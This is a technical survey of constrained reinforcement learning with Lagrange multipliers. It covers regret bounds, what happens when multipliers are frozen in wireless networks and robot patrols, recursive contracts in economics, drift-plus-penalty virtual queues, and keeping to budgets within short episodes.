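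Yu, Bae and Lee study an agent that must learn the transition probabilities during a single run without resets. They prove that, with high probability, both its regret (how far its total reward falls short of what the best constrained policy would earn) and its total constraint violation over T steps are at most of order √T, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the environment. The per-step averages of both therefore shrink like 1/√T. This is the best possible rate when both must be small, and no efficient algorithm had previously reached it with high probability in environments this general.

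The proof first treats the problem as an ordinary MDP, where known techniques give

regret + Φ(final shortfall) ≤ a term of order √T

Since Φ is never negative, this bounds the regret. It does not bound the violation, because an agent that breaks the constraint can collect more reward than the best constrained policy, which makes its regret negative. Apart from terms of order √T, each unit of shortfall adds at most λ⋆, the optimal multiplier, to the reward. If some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of ξ, then λ⋆ is at most 1/ξ, and the algorithm sets Λ = 2/ξ. Once the shortfall exceeds W = √T, each further unit is penalized by 2/ξ and adds at most 1/ξ to the reward, so the final shortfall cannot grow faster than order √T.

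The multiplier still matters even though the agent never computes it, because the designer has to make the penalty steeper than λ⋆ and so needs at least an upper bound on λ⋆.

### Why a moving multiplier gives weaker bounds

*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* presents an earlier multiplier method with bounds of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 for a bound of order √T. Yu, Bae and Lee attribute the difference to changes in the multiplier.

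The earlier method divides the run into K episodes of H steps and updates the multiplier once per episode. Treating a continuing task as a series of episodes causes an error of order K = T/H. The moving multiplier adds an error of the form

λ²/(2η) + ηKH²/2

where H² appears because the surplus can be as large as H in one episode. The best step size reduces this to order √(HT). Longer episodes make the first error smaller and the second one larger. The best compromise is H = T^(1/3), at which both are of order T^(2/3). With the Huber potential, the reward function is fixed and the second error disappears. The algorithm can therefore use longer episodes, with H = √T, which reduces the first error to order √T.

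Changing the multiplier also makes it harder to use some of the best methods for unconstrained problems, which depend on value functions that change little from one episode to the next. A new multiplier changes the reward, and therefore the value functions, even if the agent has learned nothing new about its environment.

These arguments explain why known proofs fall short, but they do not show that every multiplier method must do worse. They also apply less directly to A-CRL, where the multiplier is an input. The combined reward is then a fixed function of the state, the multiplier and the action, so updating the multiplier changes the agent's input but not the function it has learned.

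The Huber method's advantage also requires known, deterministic rewards and constraint values, so that the agent can predict its next shortfall and has to learn only the environment's transitions. The random costs in the two-round example would break this requirement. Computation grows as T^2.5, so doubling the length of the run multiplies it by almost six. The advantage disappears in problems with too many states to list, where the learner relies on linear features. The value at one level of shortfall then depends on separate estimates for many neighbouring levels, and the best bound Yu, Bae and Lee obtain is again T^(2/3). Whether an efficient algorithm can reach √T in that setting is an open question.

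In ten runs of 32,000 steps on a problem with eight states and two actions, the method had lower regret and lower constraint violation than the earlier multiplier method. Both methods used settings calculated from the exact solution of the problem, which an agent learning in an unknown environment would not have.

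## What happens when the multiplier stops being updated

In the monitoring example, if A-CRL's dual update stops after the multipliers have started cycling, the agent keeps a policy that never visits at least one of the two regions. Lu and colleagues consider this a failure because they want an algorithm to end with one good policy. In *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression*, Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2025) accept it as a property of the method and write that an operator therefore cannot stop the update at an arbitrary point.

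### What counts as a solution

Part of the disagreement is about what to call a policy. The trained network and the update rule together form a fixed program whose memory is the multiplier. The six-step cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, which solves the monitoring problem, also needs memory. If a program with memory counts as a policy, A-CRL does recover a solution, up to the loss that comes with its step size. It doesn't recover a policy that can act on the environment's state alone. It also demands more than the cycle does, because an A-CRL agent has to keep measuring the constrained rewards for as long as it runs, while an agent on the cycle only has to remember its recent moves.

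Radio networks can usually keep updating the multiplier during operation, because they serve the same users continuously and measure their data rates anyway. *Stochastic Averaging for Constrained Optimization with Application to Online Resource Allocation* (2016) notes that back-pressure and max-weight, two rules for routing and scheduling traffic, are closely linked to Lagrange duality. In such rules the queues act as multipliers. A queue grows when service falls short of demand, shrinks when service exceeds it, and never drops below zero. The queues keep changing as the network runs, and the schedule at any one instant is not used as a permanent policy.

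There are also practical reasons for this standard. *Underlay Cognitive Radios with Capacity Guarantees for Primary Users* (2012) considers radios that share a band with its licensed users. Multipliers computed in advance have to be recomputed whenever the channel statistics or the number of users changes. If the system updates them online instead, they adapt automatically and need no statistical model of the channels.

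Other deployments need a policy that works without multiplier updates. A simulator may report the strain on a robot's joint when the real robot has no sensor for it, leaving the dual update without an input. A short task may end before the multipliers complete one cycle. A guarantee over the whole trajectory also means little to a user who joins a network for a single epoch, since that user gets whatever the current policy provides.

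### Freezing the multiplier in a radio network

Uslu and colleagues measured how much performance is lost when the multipliers are frozen, using wireless networks of 100 transmitter-receiver pairs placed at random, with about eight pairs per square kilometre. The objective was the total data rate, and every receiver had to average at least 1 bit per second per hertz. Each run lasted two seconds, divided into 200 steps of 10 milliseconds. The multipliers were updated every five steps with a step size of 0.2, for 40 updates in total, and a second neural network supplied their starting values. Most of the other settings came from *State-Augmented Learnable Algorithms for Resource Management in Wireless Networks* (2022), an earlier use of the same method.

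They then built three fixed policies from the record of the running method and compared all four:

| Policy during the run | Receivers that reach the minimum rate |
|---|---|
| Multipliers keep updating | 91% |
| Multipliers frozen at their best value | 68% |
| Multipliers frozen at their average value | 78% |
| Each transmitter's power frozen at its average | 80% |

The "best" multipliers do worst because Uslu and colleagues took them from the run with the smallest maximum violation, which measures only the worst-served receiver. Multipliers can do well on that criterion and still leave many receivers slightly short of their requirements.

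Freezing the multipliers at their average is the more informative comparison because it approximates solving the dual problem and fixing the multipliers at the solution. Uslu and colleagues prove that, when the step size is small, the average over a long run nearly minimises the dual function in expectation. Freezing at this average still left 22% of receivers below their minimum, so the primal recovery problem also arises in a network of realistic size.

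All four counts are whole percentages, which suggests that they describe a single network of 100 pairs, although the test set had 64 networks. If so, the running method and the average powers differ by 11 receivers in one network, and there is no measure of how much that difference varies.

The percentages also don't show how far each receiver falls short. Under the running method, the earlier inequality, adjusted for a multiplier that doesn't start at zero, limits a receiver's shortfall to the rise in its multiplier divided by ηK, where ηK = 8. A receiver whose multiplier rose by 0.4 could be at most 0.05 below the minimum, but the table would count even that shortfall as a failure. The frozen policies have no such limit, so the table may understate the benefit of the updates.

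### Why a constant power cannot serve both neighbours

The policy's inputs in this experiment include the long-term strength of each channel, which doesn't change during a run, but not the rapid fading. When the multipliers are frozen, all the inputs are constant, so the outputs are too. Each of the three frozen policies therefore holds its power settings constant for two seconds.

Suppose two pairs are so close together that each receiver hears both transmitters equally well, and that a transmitter at full power is 15 times as strong as the noise. A receiver's rate is

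log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference))

To reach a rate of 1, the signal must be at least as strong as the noise and interference combined. Each transmitter would then have to be stronger than the other, so no constant setting can satisfy both receivers. Taking turns satisfies both easily:

| What the two transmitters do | Average rate of each receiver |
|---|---|
| Both at full power | 0.95 |
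| Both at half power | 0.91 |
| Take turns at full power | 2.00 |

The second row holds both transmitters at their average power from the third, as in the last of the frozen policies.

Fixing the multipliers at their optimal values does not satisfy the minimum rates here. The total rate is 4 whichever transmitter is active, so sharing the time to meet both minimum rates does not reduce the total, and both optimal multipliers are zero. A maximiser at these multipliers leaves one transmitter on permanently and the other off. The graph neural network that Uslu and colleagues used treats users symmetrically by design. When the pairs are exactly alike and their multipliers are equal, it gives them the same power, and neither receiver reaches its minimum. Once the multipliers differ, the network can give more power to the pair with the larger one.

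The plots show this switching. In one test network, two neighbouring transmitter-receiver pairs interfered strongly, and only one of the two transmitters was active in any update window. Both receivers averaged more than the minimum rate.

However, the two transmitters can share the channel without multipliers. At every step, each one could toss its own fair coin and transmit at full power on heads. Each transmitter would then be on alone a quarter of the time and on with the other another quarter, so each receiver would average 4/4 + 0.95/4, or about 1.24. This policy never changes, needs no feedback or communication, and meets both constraints. If a shared coin instead chooses one transmitter at each step, the average rises to 2, the same as taking turns.

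The ablation includes no random policy of this kind. Uslu and colleagues note that optimal solutions to their problem are in general stochastic, but all their frozen policies are deterministic. Their result shows that a constant power setting is a poor substitute for the running method, but not how a well-chosen random policy would perform.

Behmandpoor, Patrinos and Moonen find such a policy in *Learning-Based Resource Allocation with Dynamic Data Rate Constraints*. They use stochastic gradient descent to learn a probability distribution over which users are active, so that the rates meet their constraints in expectation. The diffusion model described earlier is another example, and it fell short only for the worst-served receivers. These results suggest that a fixed random policy recovers much of what freezing the multiplier loses, though perhaps not all.

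### Robots that take turns

Multi-robot patrols pose a similar conflict. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) explains it with one robot and two areas, much as in the monitoring example. The optimal multipliers are equal, so the robot can't use them to decide where to go.

The main reward in this work is zero everywhere, so P⋆ = 0. If the thresholds leave some slack, a policy with a surplus on every constraint scores above zero unless all the multipliers are zero. The dual function therefore reaches its minimum only when all the multipliers are zero. The combined reward is then also zero, so every policy maximises it, including one that never moves the robot.

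Agorio and colleagues let the multipliers cycle instead, as A-CRL does. They say that averaging the multipliers cannot replace cycling, because the argument that averaged multipliers are optimal relies on a convex primal problem. That reason is mistaken, since the dual function is convex whether or not the primal problem is, and the proof by Uslu and colleagues relies only on the dual function's convexity. A better objection is that optimal multipliers would not determine what the robots should do. Averaging the robots' behaviour would require them to share a source of randomness, as noted earlier.

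In the 2024 experiment by Agorio and colleagues, two simulated robots had to keep each of four zones occupied at least 30% of the time. The targets add up to 120%, so one robot could not meet them alone. The robots could communicate only when they were within 2.5 metres of each other, which was about 30% of the time, and they updated their multipliers every 1,000 steps. Over 200,000 steps, average occupancy reached the target in all four zones.

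One plot shows the robots' policies at a fixed multiplier. Two zones had a weight of 5, the other two had weights of 2.5 and 0, and the robots headed for different zones. The multipliers could not have determined which zone each robot chose. However, each robot has its own trained policy, so training can assign roles that the multipliers do not specify. Freezing the multipliers may therefore do less harm than the one-robot example suggests.

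The 2025 experiment used five simulated robots and six zones, on a floor plan with three offices and three laboratories. The zones' targets were 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. The robots exchanged one-bit messages about which zones were occupied, but only when they were in line of sight or within five metres of each other. Every zone met its target in all five runs of 40,000 steps.

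The accompanying theorem guarantees less than this. Each robot shrinks its multipliers by 1% at every update so that errors from late messages fade. Because of this shrinkage, the theorem allows each zone to fall short by √(0.01 × 6), or about 24 percentage points, which is more than the whole target for the two easiest zones. In practice, at least one zone also missed its target when the communication range was well below four metres, even though the updates never stopped.

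These patrols are good evidence that cycling multipliers can coordinate a team, but weak evidence that the team needs them. The targets could be met without cycling multipliers if four of the five robots stayed in the zones with targets of 30% to 60% and the fifth divided its time between the other two. The trained robots came close to this arrangement. Each spent much of its time in one zone, and the robot assigned to the 20% zone also did most of the patrolling in the 10% zone. In the 2024 task, each robot could similarly alternate between two zones, pausing in each for a random time. Neither paper compares its method with a fixed random policy or with frozen multipliers, and because the main reward is zero, the experiments cannot test optimality.

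### When freezing does no harm

The radio and patrol experiments both involve users or zones that have to share time, but many constrained problems do not. Suppose two users share a link of capacity 1, and each values a rate x at log x. At a price of λ per unit, each user chooses x = 1/λ, so the optimal price is 2 and each user gets half of the link. If the price freezes at 2.02 instead, each user takes about 0.495, so a 1% error in the multiplier causes an error of about 1% in the allocation.

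The maximiser is unique here because the logarithm is strictly concave. *Safe Dual Gradient Method for Network Utility Maximization Problems* (2022) cites a more general result for network problems with strongly concave utilities. After T updates, the last allocation can be within order 1/T of the optimum, although earlier allocations may exceed capacity.

If a CMDP has a unique maximiser at λ⋆, freezing the multiplier there is harmless, since that maximiser must be the constrained optimum. But this rarely happens in a finite CMDP when a constraint has a positive multiplier. Some deterministic policy always maximises a weighted reward, so a unique maximiser would have to be deterministic, and it would also have to meet the threshold exactly. There are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so this is possible for only finitely many thresholds. A small change in the threshold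 would either make the constraint irrelevant or create a tie between maximisers. Freezing is therefore safest in problems with smooth, strictly concave trade-offs, or with a term such as the entropy bonus that makes the maximiser unique.

Freezing the multiplier can be safe even with a tie if there is only one constraint. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Control for Reliable Mission-Critical Wireless Transmission* (2022) minimises transmit power while keeping the probability of a successful transmission above a target. If some multiplier's policy meets the target exactly, so does the policy at the optimal multiplier. If none does, the policy at the optimal multiplier exceeds the target, so it is reliable but may use more power than a random mixture would.

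Similarly, in the earlier two-armed bandit, an agent with its multiplier frozen just above 1 always chooses the second arm. It earns a constraint reward of 1 when it needs only 0.7, and gives up 0.3 of main reward. This agent still satisfies its constraint, whereas in the monitoring example freezing the multiplier at any value leads to a violation.

### A test with shuffled policies

A simple replay could test whether the multipliers need to keep updating once they have produced the right mixture of policies. In the power-control experiment, this would mean recording the 40 power settings from a run, shuffling them, and replaying them on the same network with new fading and no multipliers. The transmit powers do not affect the channels, so the order should make little difference on average. If the replay serves about as many receivers as the running method, the updates were needed only to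 find the mixture. If it serves clearly fewer, the multipliers must also be correcting for bad luck within each run.

A second version would let each transmitter draw independently from its own recorded powers. The difference between the two replays would show how much the results depend on neighbours synchronising their turns. The comparison should also include a directly optimised distribution, like the one Behmandpoor and colleagues computed. It should cover all 64 test networks and report the size of each shortfall.

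Since radio networks are the easier case, the test also needs a patrol version. It should raise the targets from a total of 210% to close to what five robots can achieve, and penalize travel so that the task has a reward as well as constraints. As in the comparison proposed earlier, the fixed policy would be fitted to the log of the running method, but here it would also have a shared random signal. One doorway would close partway through the test. If the fixed policy keeps up until the doorway closes and falls behind afterwards, continued updating is useful for adaptation, but the solution itself does not depend on it. If the fixed policy falls behind from the start, even when fitted to plenty of data, then Uslu and colleagues are right that the system has to keep running its updates.

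## Multipliers as state variables in economics

Economists were using multipliers as state variables more than 25 years before A-CRL. They use them for contracts in which one party must make promises about the future to stop the other from leaving. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019), first circulated in 1994, gives the general method. Other economists applied it to optimal taxation and international business cycles long before it was published.

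### A household that may walk away

Koeppl (2014), in *Dynamic Contracts*, describes an insurer and a household with a random income. Each period, the insurer takes the income y and pays the household an amount c to consume. The household can leave at any time and live on its own income from then on. It stays only if

u(c) + β · (expected utility promised from next period on) ≥ u(y) + β · v

where u is the utility of consumption, β is the discount factor and v is the expected utility of living on its own income forever.

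Suppose utility is logarithmic, β is 0.9, and income is 1 or 4 with equal probability. The household starts with an income of 1, and the insurer offers the least generous contract the household will accept. Under the optimal contract, the household consumes 1 per period until it first earns 4, and 2.14 per period from then on. Whenever it earns 4, it gives up 1.86 in return for a guarantee that its consumption will not fall back to 1.

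Ordinary dynamic programming cannot find this contract. It makes each choice a function of the current state, which works only if past events alone limit what is possible now, as Marcet and Marimon explain in a 2009 draft. In this contract, future payments also help determine whether today's payment is enough to keep the household from leaving. When income is 1, the right payment is 1 before the first high income and 2.14 after it, so it can't be a function of income alone. An insurer that solved the problem again when income fell back to 1 would cut the payment to 1. A household that foresaw this would leave as soon as it earned 4.

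### The accumulated multiplier

We can give the staying constraint in each period t its own multiplier, αₜ. The constraint covers utility in period t and in every later period, so αₜ adds weight to all of them. Collecting terms, the total weight on utility in period t is

Mₜ = φ + α₀ + α₁ + … + αₜ

where φ is the multiplier on the utility promised at the start. The best payment satisfies u′(cₜ) = 1/Mₜ, which for logarithmic utility is just cₜ = Mₜ. In the example, the weight is 1 until the first income of 4, when the constraint binds and the weight jumps to 2.14.

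The weight records everything the insurer needs to know about the past, so the problem has a recursive form again:

W(M, y) = min over α ≥ 0 of max over c of { y − c + M·u(c) + α·(u(c) − u(y) − βv) + β·E[W(M + α, y′)] }

Here y′ is next period's income, and M + α is next period's weight. An insurer that solves next period's problem with this weight keeps its earlier promises.

The older approach uses promised utility as the state variable, so the solver must first compute which promises the insurer can keep. The multiplier method avoids this step because any non-negative weight is allowed.

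### Messner and Pavoni's counterexample

The method relies on each weight corresponding to a single promise. *On the Recursive Saddle Point Method* (Messner and Pavoni, 2004) shows what goes wrong when a weight does not. In the paper's example, a principal shares a constant income with an agent, and both value money linearly. Suppose the income is 3 per period, the principal can pay the agent between 0 and 2 per period, and β is again 0.9. In every period, the discounted total of current and future payments to the agent must be at least 10, the value of receiving 1 per period forever.

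Paying 1 forever is optimal. So is paying less at first and more later, as long as the total from the start is exactly 10 and the total from every later period is at least 10.

The multiplier method gives the principal a weight of 1 and the agent an initial weight of 0. In the first period, the multiplier raises the agent's weight to 1, where it stays. Moving a unit of money from one to the other no longer changes the weighted total, so every payment is a maximiser. The method's remaining conditions only require the first payment to be between 0 and 1 and each later one to be between 0 and 2. Nothing links the payments to each other, so the method accepts all of these streams:

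| Payments | Agent's total | Principal's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 forever | 10 | 20 | optimal |
| 0 forever | 0 | 30 | breaks the constraint |
| 1, then 2 forever | 19 | 11 | meets the constraint but wastes money |

The method still correctly computes the principal's optimal value as 20. It allows a payment of 0 today because later payments, such as 1.11 per period from tomorrow, could make up for it. But the weights are the same tomorrow, so it allows 0 again, and the principal can put off paying forever.

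The monitoring example has the same kind of tie at the multipliers (1, 1). Messner and Pavoni point out that checking a proposed solution afterwards is not a general remedy, because there are infinitely many constraints to check.

The failure does not require an infinite horizon. Cole and Kubler (2011), in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, reproduce it by minimizing the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, a₁ and a₂, subject to the sum being at least 1. The optimal multiplier is 1. If a₁ is 1/2, then a₂ must also be 1/2, but a solver given only the multiplier has no basis for choosing that value over any other.

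### Strict concavity, an extra state variable or a lottery

The simplest reply is to exclude ties. In their 2009 draft, Marcet and Marimon thank Messner and Pavoni for pointing out the problem and consider only cases with a unique policy, which strict concavity guarantees. The insurance contract has no ties because the household's logarithmic utility is strictly concave, so each weight corresponds to one level of consumption. But Messner and Pavoni note that many problems with incentive constraints are not concave. Allowing lotteries makes them concave, but usually not strictly, so the ties remain.

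Another reply, given in *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability* (Marimon and Werner, 2021), is to add a state variable. Where the value function is smooth, its slope in the agent's weight equals the agent's promised utility. In Messner and Pavoni's example, the slope is 10 when the weight is below 1 and 20 when it is above 1. At the kink, where the weight is exactly 1, any promise from 10 to 20 is consistent with the weight. Marimon and Werner therefore carry a particular slope along with the multiplier and require later choices to deliver the corresponding utility.

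If the principal pays 0 in the first period, for example, the agent's promised total must rise to (10 − 0)/0.9, or 11.11. Recording this number rules out both bad streams in the table. Sauté RL updates its remaining budget with the same formula, except that a budget is a maximum still to be spent and a promise is a minimum still to be delivered. The multiplier is therefore no longer ambiguous when the state also includes a quantity much like a remaining budget.

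Cole and Kubler use a lottery to avoid carrying a continuous promise in the state. When a weight is consistent with a range of promises, they keep only the two ends of the range and draw one of them at the end of each period, with probabilities that make the average equal the required promise. The state then needs only the multiplier and a marker for "high" or "low".

In Messner and Pavoni's example, a principal that pays 0 today can run a lottery that gives "high" with probability 1/9 and "low" with probability 8/9. After "high", the agent gets 2 per period forever, worth 20. After "low", the agent is owed 10, and the principal can pay 0 and run the lottery again. The average promise is 11.11, so the agent's expected total is always at least 10. With one agent, the lottery has to cover at most two endpoints, but with several agents the possible promises form a region with more corners, and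 the lottery has to cover more of them.

### Problems with a duality gap

In these examples, the multiplier method at least finds the right value, but it can fail to do even that if the problem is not concave. *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments* (Shen, Kübler and Zhou, 2026) shows that the order of the minimum and the maximum then matters, and that in general neither order gives the right value unless lotteries are allowed. Each order gives the value of some problem with lotteries.

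In their two-period example, a principal makes payments c₁ and c₂, each between 0 and 1, to an agent who likes risk. The principal wants to pay as little as possible in total, subject to c₁² + βc₂² ≥ 0.8. With β = 0.95, the costs are:

| What the principal can randomise | Order that gives this value | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | neither | 0.894 |
| The second payment | maximum over c₁, then minimum over the multiplier | 0.842 |
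| Both payments | minimum over the multiplier, then maximum over c₁ | 0.800 |

In the second row, the multiplier can respond to the first payment, so the constraint has to hold for whatever first payment the principal makes. In the third row, the multiplier is fixed beforehand, and the constraint needs to hold only on average. The principal pays 1 in the first period with probability 0.8 and otherwise pays nothing at all.

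Shen and colleagues argue that the second kind of lottery makes more economic sense in many applications. In a model of random taxes, for example, households learn this period's tax before they decide how much to work and save. The third kind of lottery would violate their budget constraints in some outcomes.

Shen and colleagues find the probabilities with an algorithm that resembles a dual update. It repeatedly picks a maximising action for the current multipliers, then raises or lowers the multipliers in steps that shrink over time. The lottery gives each action a probability equal to its share of the total step size. In the third row of the table, the multiplier stays close to 1. A first payment of 1 exceeds the requirement by 0.2 and lowers the multiplier, while a payment of 0 falls short by 0.8 and raises the multiplier four times as much. The algorithm therefore picks 1 about 80% of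 the time, which is the optimal probability.

### An optimal multiplier and a fixed rule

The comparison with A-CRL here is our own, not taken from the economics papers. The algorithm just described and A-CRL both get a randomised solution from the actions chosen as a multiplier moves back and forth across a value at which actions tie. The algorithm computes the whole lottery before the principal draws from it, while an A-CRL agent carries out the actions as it goes and updates the multiplier with a fixed step size. Plain averaging of the algorithm's actions is safe because it works on one state at a time.

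The zero duality gap of CMDPs is consistent with this. A CMDP allows randomized policies and constrains only expectations, as in the third row of the table, so putting the minimum first gives the right value.

The multipliers change for different reasons. In a recursive contract, the increase α is part of the solution and is just large enough to keep the household from leaving, given everything that may happen later. The accumulated weight never falls. In A-CRL, the multiplier follows a fixed gradient step that can raise or lower it, and it responds to a shortfall only after the shortfall has happened.

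If a contract has only one constraint, imposed at the start, its multiplier never changes after the first period. In a CMDP, the multiplier would likewise stay at λ⋆ throughout, and the primal recovery problem would return. The economic theory therefore explains why an agent might need a multiplier in its state, but it doesn't justify how A-CRL updates that multiplier. The justification for the updates comes from the separate argument about long-run averages.

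Applying A-CRL's rule to Messner and Pavoni's example shows the difference. Suppose the target for the average payment is 1 and the step size is 0.4. The principal pays 0 when the multiplier is below 1 and 2 when it is above 1. After three payments of 0, the multiplier alternates between 1.2 and 0.8, and the payments alternate between 2 and 0. The long-run average is exactly 1, so the principal neither puts off payment forever nor overpays forever. But the agent's discounted total alternates between 10.53 and 9.47, so it is about 5% too low in every other period, and an agent who was free to leave would do so in the first of those periods.

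A-CRL's fixed update rule needs much less information, however, because it uses only the payments already made. To compute α, the insurer must know how likely each income is and what the household could get by leaving, and must solve for W before the contract starts. A-CRL's shortfall in this example also shrinks as the agent becomes more patient, to about 0.5% when β is 0.99.

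## Keeping to a constraint within one episode

Many tasks end long before a long-run average means much. A delivery round may last an hour, and a chatbot's reply may be only a few hundred words. A-CRL's theorem applies to infinitely long runs, so for shorter tasks we need to know how far short of the constraint an agent can be when it stops.

### A bound that holds throughout a run

The earlier inequality for the shortfall supplies such a limit. For a multiplier that may start above zero, it becomes

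average shortfall on constraint i over K epochs ≤ (final λᵢ − initial λᵢ) / (ηK)

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this inequality inside a proof by contradiction about infinite runs, but it is just as true for ten epochs.

The K epochs can begin anywhere in a run. In the six-epoch cycle of the monitoring example, both multipliers stay between 9/12 and 13/12, a range of 1/3. With η = 0.5, an agent on that cycle can therefore fall behind by at most (1/3)/0.5 = 2/3 of an epoch over any stretch, or about seven steps if an epoch has ten. That would be good enough for most purposes, but an agent whose multipliers start at zero has to reach the cycle first.

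### The start-up phase

At first the agent alternates between R0 and whichever region has the larger multiplier. That region changes after almost every epoch, so each one gets about 25% of the agent's time instead of the required third. This shortfall of 1/12 raises each multiplier by η/12 per epoch on average. The agent starts to stay in a region for a whole epoch only after the multipliers reach 1, which takes about 12/η epochs.

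With η = 0.5 this comes to 24 epochs, though the exact number is 23 because the cut-off at zero discards a small surplus in the first epoch. With η = 0.01 the start-up takes about 1,200 epochs, or 12,000 steps at ten steps per epoch. The original experiment on this problem used η = 0.5 and ran for 1,000 epochs, which would have been too short to complete the start-up with η = 0.01.

The agent never makes up the visits it missed during the start-up. Once the multipliers hover around 1, each region gets a third of the agent's time, so its deficit stays at about 1/η epochs. The average still converges to a third because the same deficit is spread over more and more epochs. The agent spent half of the 12/η start-up epochs in R0, where the optimum allows a third, and so gained 2/η epochs there. The two regions together lost 2/η epochs, so the agent traded visits for reward one for one, as multipliers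 of 1 imply.

| Step size η | Start-up, in epochs | Lasting deficit per region, in epochs | Largest long-run loss of reward under the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 2 | 0.139 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 10 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 1,200 | 100 | 0.003 |

The last column gives the worst case, ηB²/2, where B² = 5/9 is the squared length of the largest surplus vector. In this example the agent loses no reward in the long run at η = 0.5, but in other cases a step that large can lose a lot of reward, as it did for the earlier agent that alternated between spending and saving.

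A multiplier that starts at zero and settles near λ⋆ leaves a deficit of about λ⋆/η epochs, so the average shortfall takes about λ⋆/(ηε) epochs to drop to ε. To get within one percentage point of the threshold, the monitoring agent needs 200 epochs at η = 0.5 and 10,000 at η = 0.01. If the length of the episode is known in advance, a step size proportional to 1/√K makes both the shortfall and the worst-case loss of reward shrink like 1/√K.

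An operator can also make up the deficit by setting the thresholds slightly higher than the task requires. Suppose the operator raises both thresholds from 1/3 to 0.35. After the start-up, the agent exceeds the original target by 1/60 of an epoch in every epoch, so it clears the deficit about 60/η epochs into the run, which is 120 epochs at η = 0.5 and 6,000 at η = 0.01. However, the agent's time in R0 falls from 33% to 30%.

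The multipliers can also start near λ⋆, for instance at values that a second network has learned to predict. In the monitoring example, starting them at (1, 1) would remove almost all of the start-up period.

The delay comes from the conflict with the main reward. In the four-region experiment the main reward was zero, so even a tiny positive multiplier would determine where an exact maximiser goes. Those runs met their targets with η = 0.01, but they are little guide to how long the start-up would last in a task where the main reward conflicts with the constraints.

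### Virtual queues

Network engineers have long dealt with the same trade-off. Their method is Lyapunov optimisation, which Michael Neely and others developed for controlling queues. To see the connection, divide a multiplier by the step size and call the result Q. The dual update becomes

new Q = max{0, Q + shortfall in this epoch}

and maximising the combined reward is the same as maximising V · r₀ + Q · (r − c), where V = 1/η. Q behaves like a queue in which unmet requirements wait for service. *Stochastic Optimization for Markov Modulated Networks* (2009) calls it a virtual queue and explains its purpose: if the queue is stable, the time average must satisfy the constraint. The designer can then forget about averages and concentrate on keeping queues short.

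The standard algorithm, drift-plus-penalty, measures congestion by half the squared length of the queue vector. In each time slot it picks the action that minimises a bound on the growth of this quantity plus V times a penalty, such as the power used. *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization* (2014) obtains the bound by squaring the queue update. The proof that A-CRL's reward is near-optimal expands the squared length of the multiplier vector in the same way.

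According to *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization* (2010), the average penalty is within B/V of the optimum for a constant B, while the average backlog is of order V. *Energy-Aware Wireless Scheduling with Near Optimal Backlog and Convergence Time Tradeoffs* (2014) also gives the convergence time. For an error of order ε = 1/V, the backlog is of order 1/ε and the convergence time is of order 1/ε², so halving the error doubles the backlog and quadruples the convergence time. The monitoring example fits this pattern, since with η = 0.01 its average shortfall takes 10,000 epochs to fall to 0.01.

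The same paper illustrates the start-up with a small example. A transmitter with one queue of data can use power to transmit in each slot. Under drift-plus-penalty, it transmits only if the queue length times the current channel rate is at least V. With V = 100 and a channel that carries at most two packets per slot, it sends nothing until 50 packets are waiting. A larger V saves power by delaying transmission until channel conditions are good, but the data stay in the queue longer.

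Two refinements from this literature are relevant to short episodes. According to the 2010 paper, starting the queue with fictitious entries, called place-holder backlog, can often improve the bounds on the queue. The counterpart in A-CRL is an initial multiplier above zero. *A Probabilistic Sample Path Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty Algorithm* (2015) examines single runs instead of expectations, and how long the algorithm needs to get within order ε with high probability. This is closer to what an operator with only one episode wants to know.

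None of this makes the shortfall in a given episode zero. A virtual queue has to contain something before it influences the agent's choices.

### Reacting to a deficit and planning for it

An A-CRL policy doesn't account for future changes in its multiplier, while a budget-augmented policy can learn to save some of its budget for later. This difference matters most when rewards change during an episode.

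Suppose an episode has ten steps and a cost budget of 5. The agent can spend one unit at each step. A unit earns a reward of 1 in the first five steps and 3 in the last five, so the best plan is to save the whole budget for the second half and earn 15. An agent that sees the step number and its remaining budget can learn this plan.

Suppose an agent spends whenever the reward exceeds its multiplier λ, and a dual update follows every step. The allowance is half a unit per step, so λ rises by η/2 when the agent spends and falls by η/2 when it doesn't.

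| Agent | Units spent, with a budget of 5 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget as input | 5 | 15 |
| λ starts at 0, η = 0.2 | 10 | 20 |
| λ starts at 0, η = 0.8 | 9 | 19 |
| λ starts at 0, η = 4 | 6 | 12 |
| λ starts at 2, η = 0.8 | 6 | 16 |
| λ starts at 2, η = 0.2 | 5 | 15 |

When λ starts at zero, updating it with a small step size barely restrains the agent. A very large step size restrains the agent but forces it to use units at an even rate, so it misses some of the time steps when a unit is worth 3.

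In the rows that start at 2, the agent with η = 0.8 still overspends, which is more surprising because any constant multiplier between 1 and 3 is optimal here. The agent correctly saves for three steps, but the savings register as a surplus in the dual update, which lowers λ to 0.8. The agent then spends a unit for a reward of 1. With η = 0.2, the multiplier never drops that far. So within a single episode, a large step is needed to correct a bad starting value, but a small step works best when the starting value is already good.

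The budget-augmented agent instead relies on what it learned in training. If the second half of the episode offered no reward, the agent would gain nothing from the budget it had saved, although it would still be within its limit. And if it doesn't know which actions incur costs in an environment, it can't plan well how to use its budget.

### A remaining budget in an unfamiliar task

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues address that last difficulty in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In in-context reinforcement learning, a network reads the history of its own attempts at a task and improves from one episode to the next without changing its weights. Their method, SCARED, also gives the network its remaining budget, which starts at a chosen limit, falls with each cost, and resets when the next episode starts.

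In one test environment, the agent moves on a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles and a goal, and sees only its own position. Stepping on an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. The agent can find obstacles only by running into them, so its remaining budget limits how much more it can explore. With one unit left, it can still try one unknown cell, but with nothing left, only cells it has already found to be free are certain to be safe.

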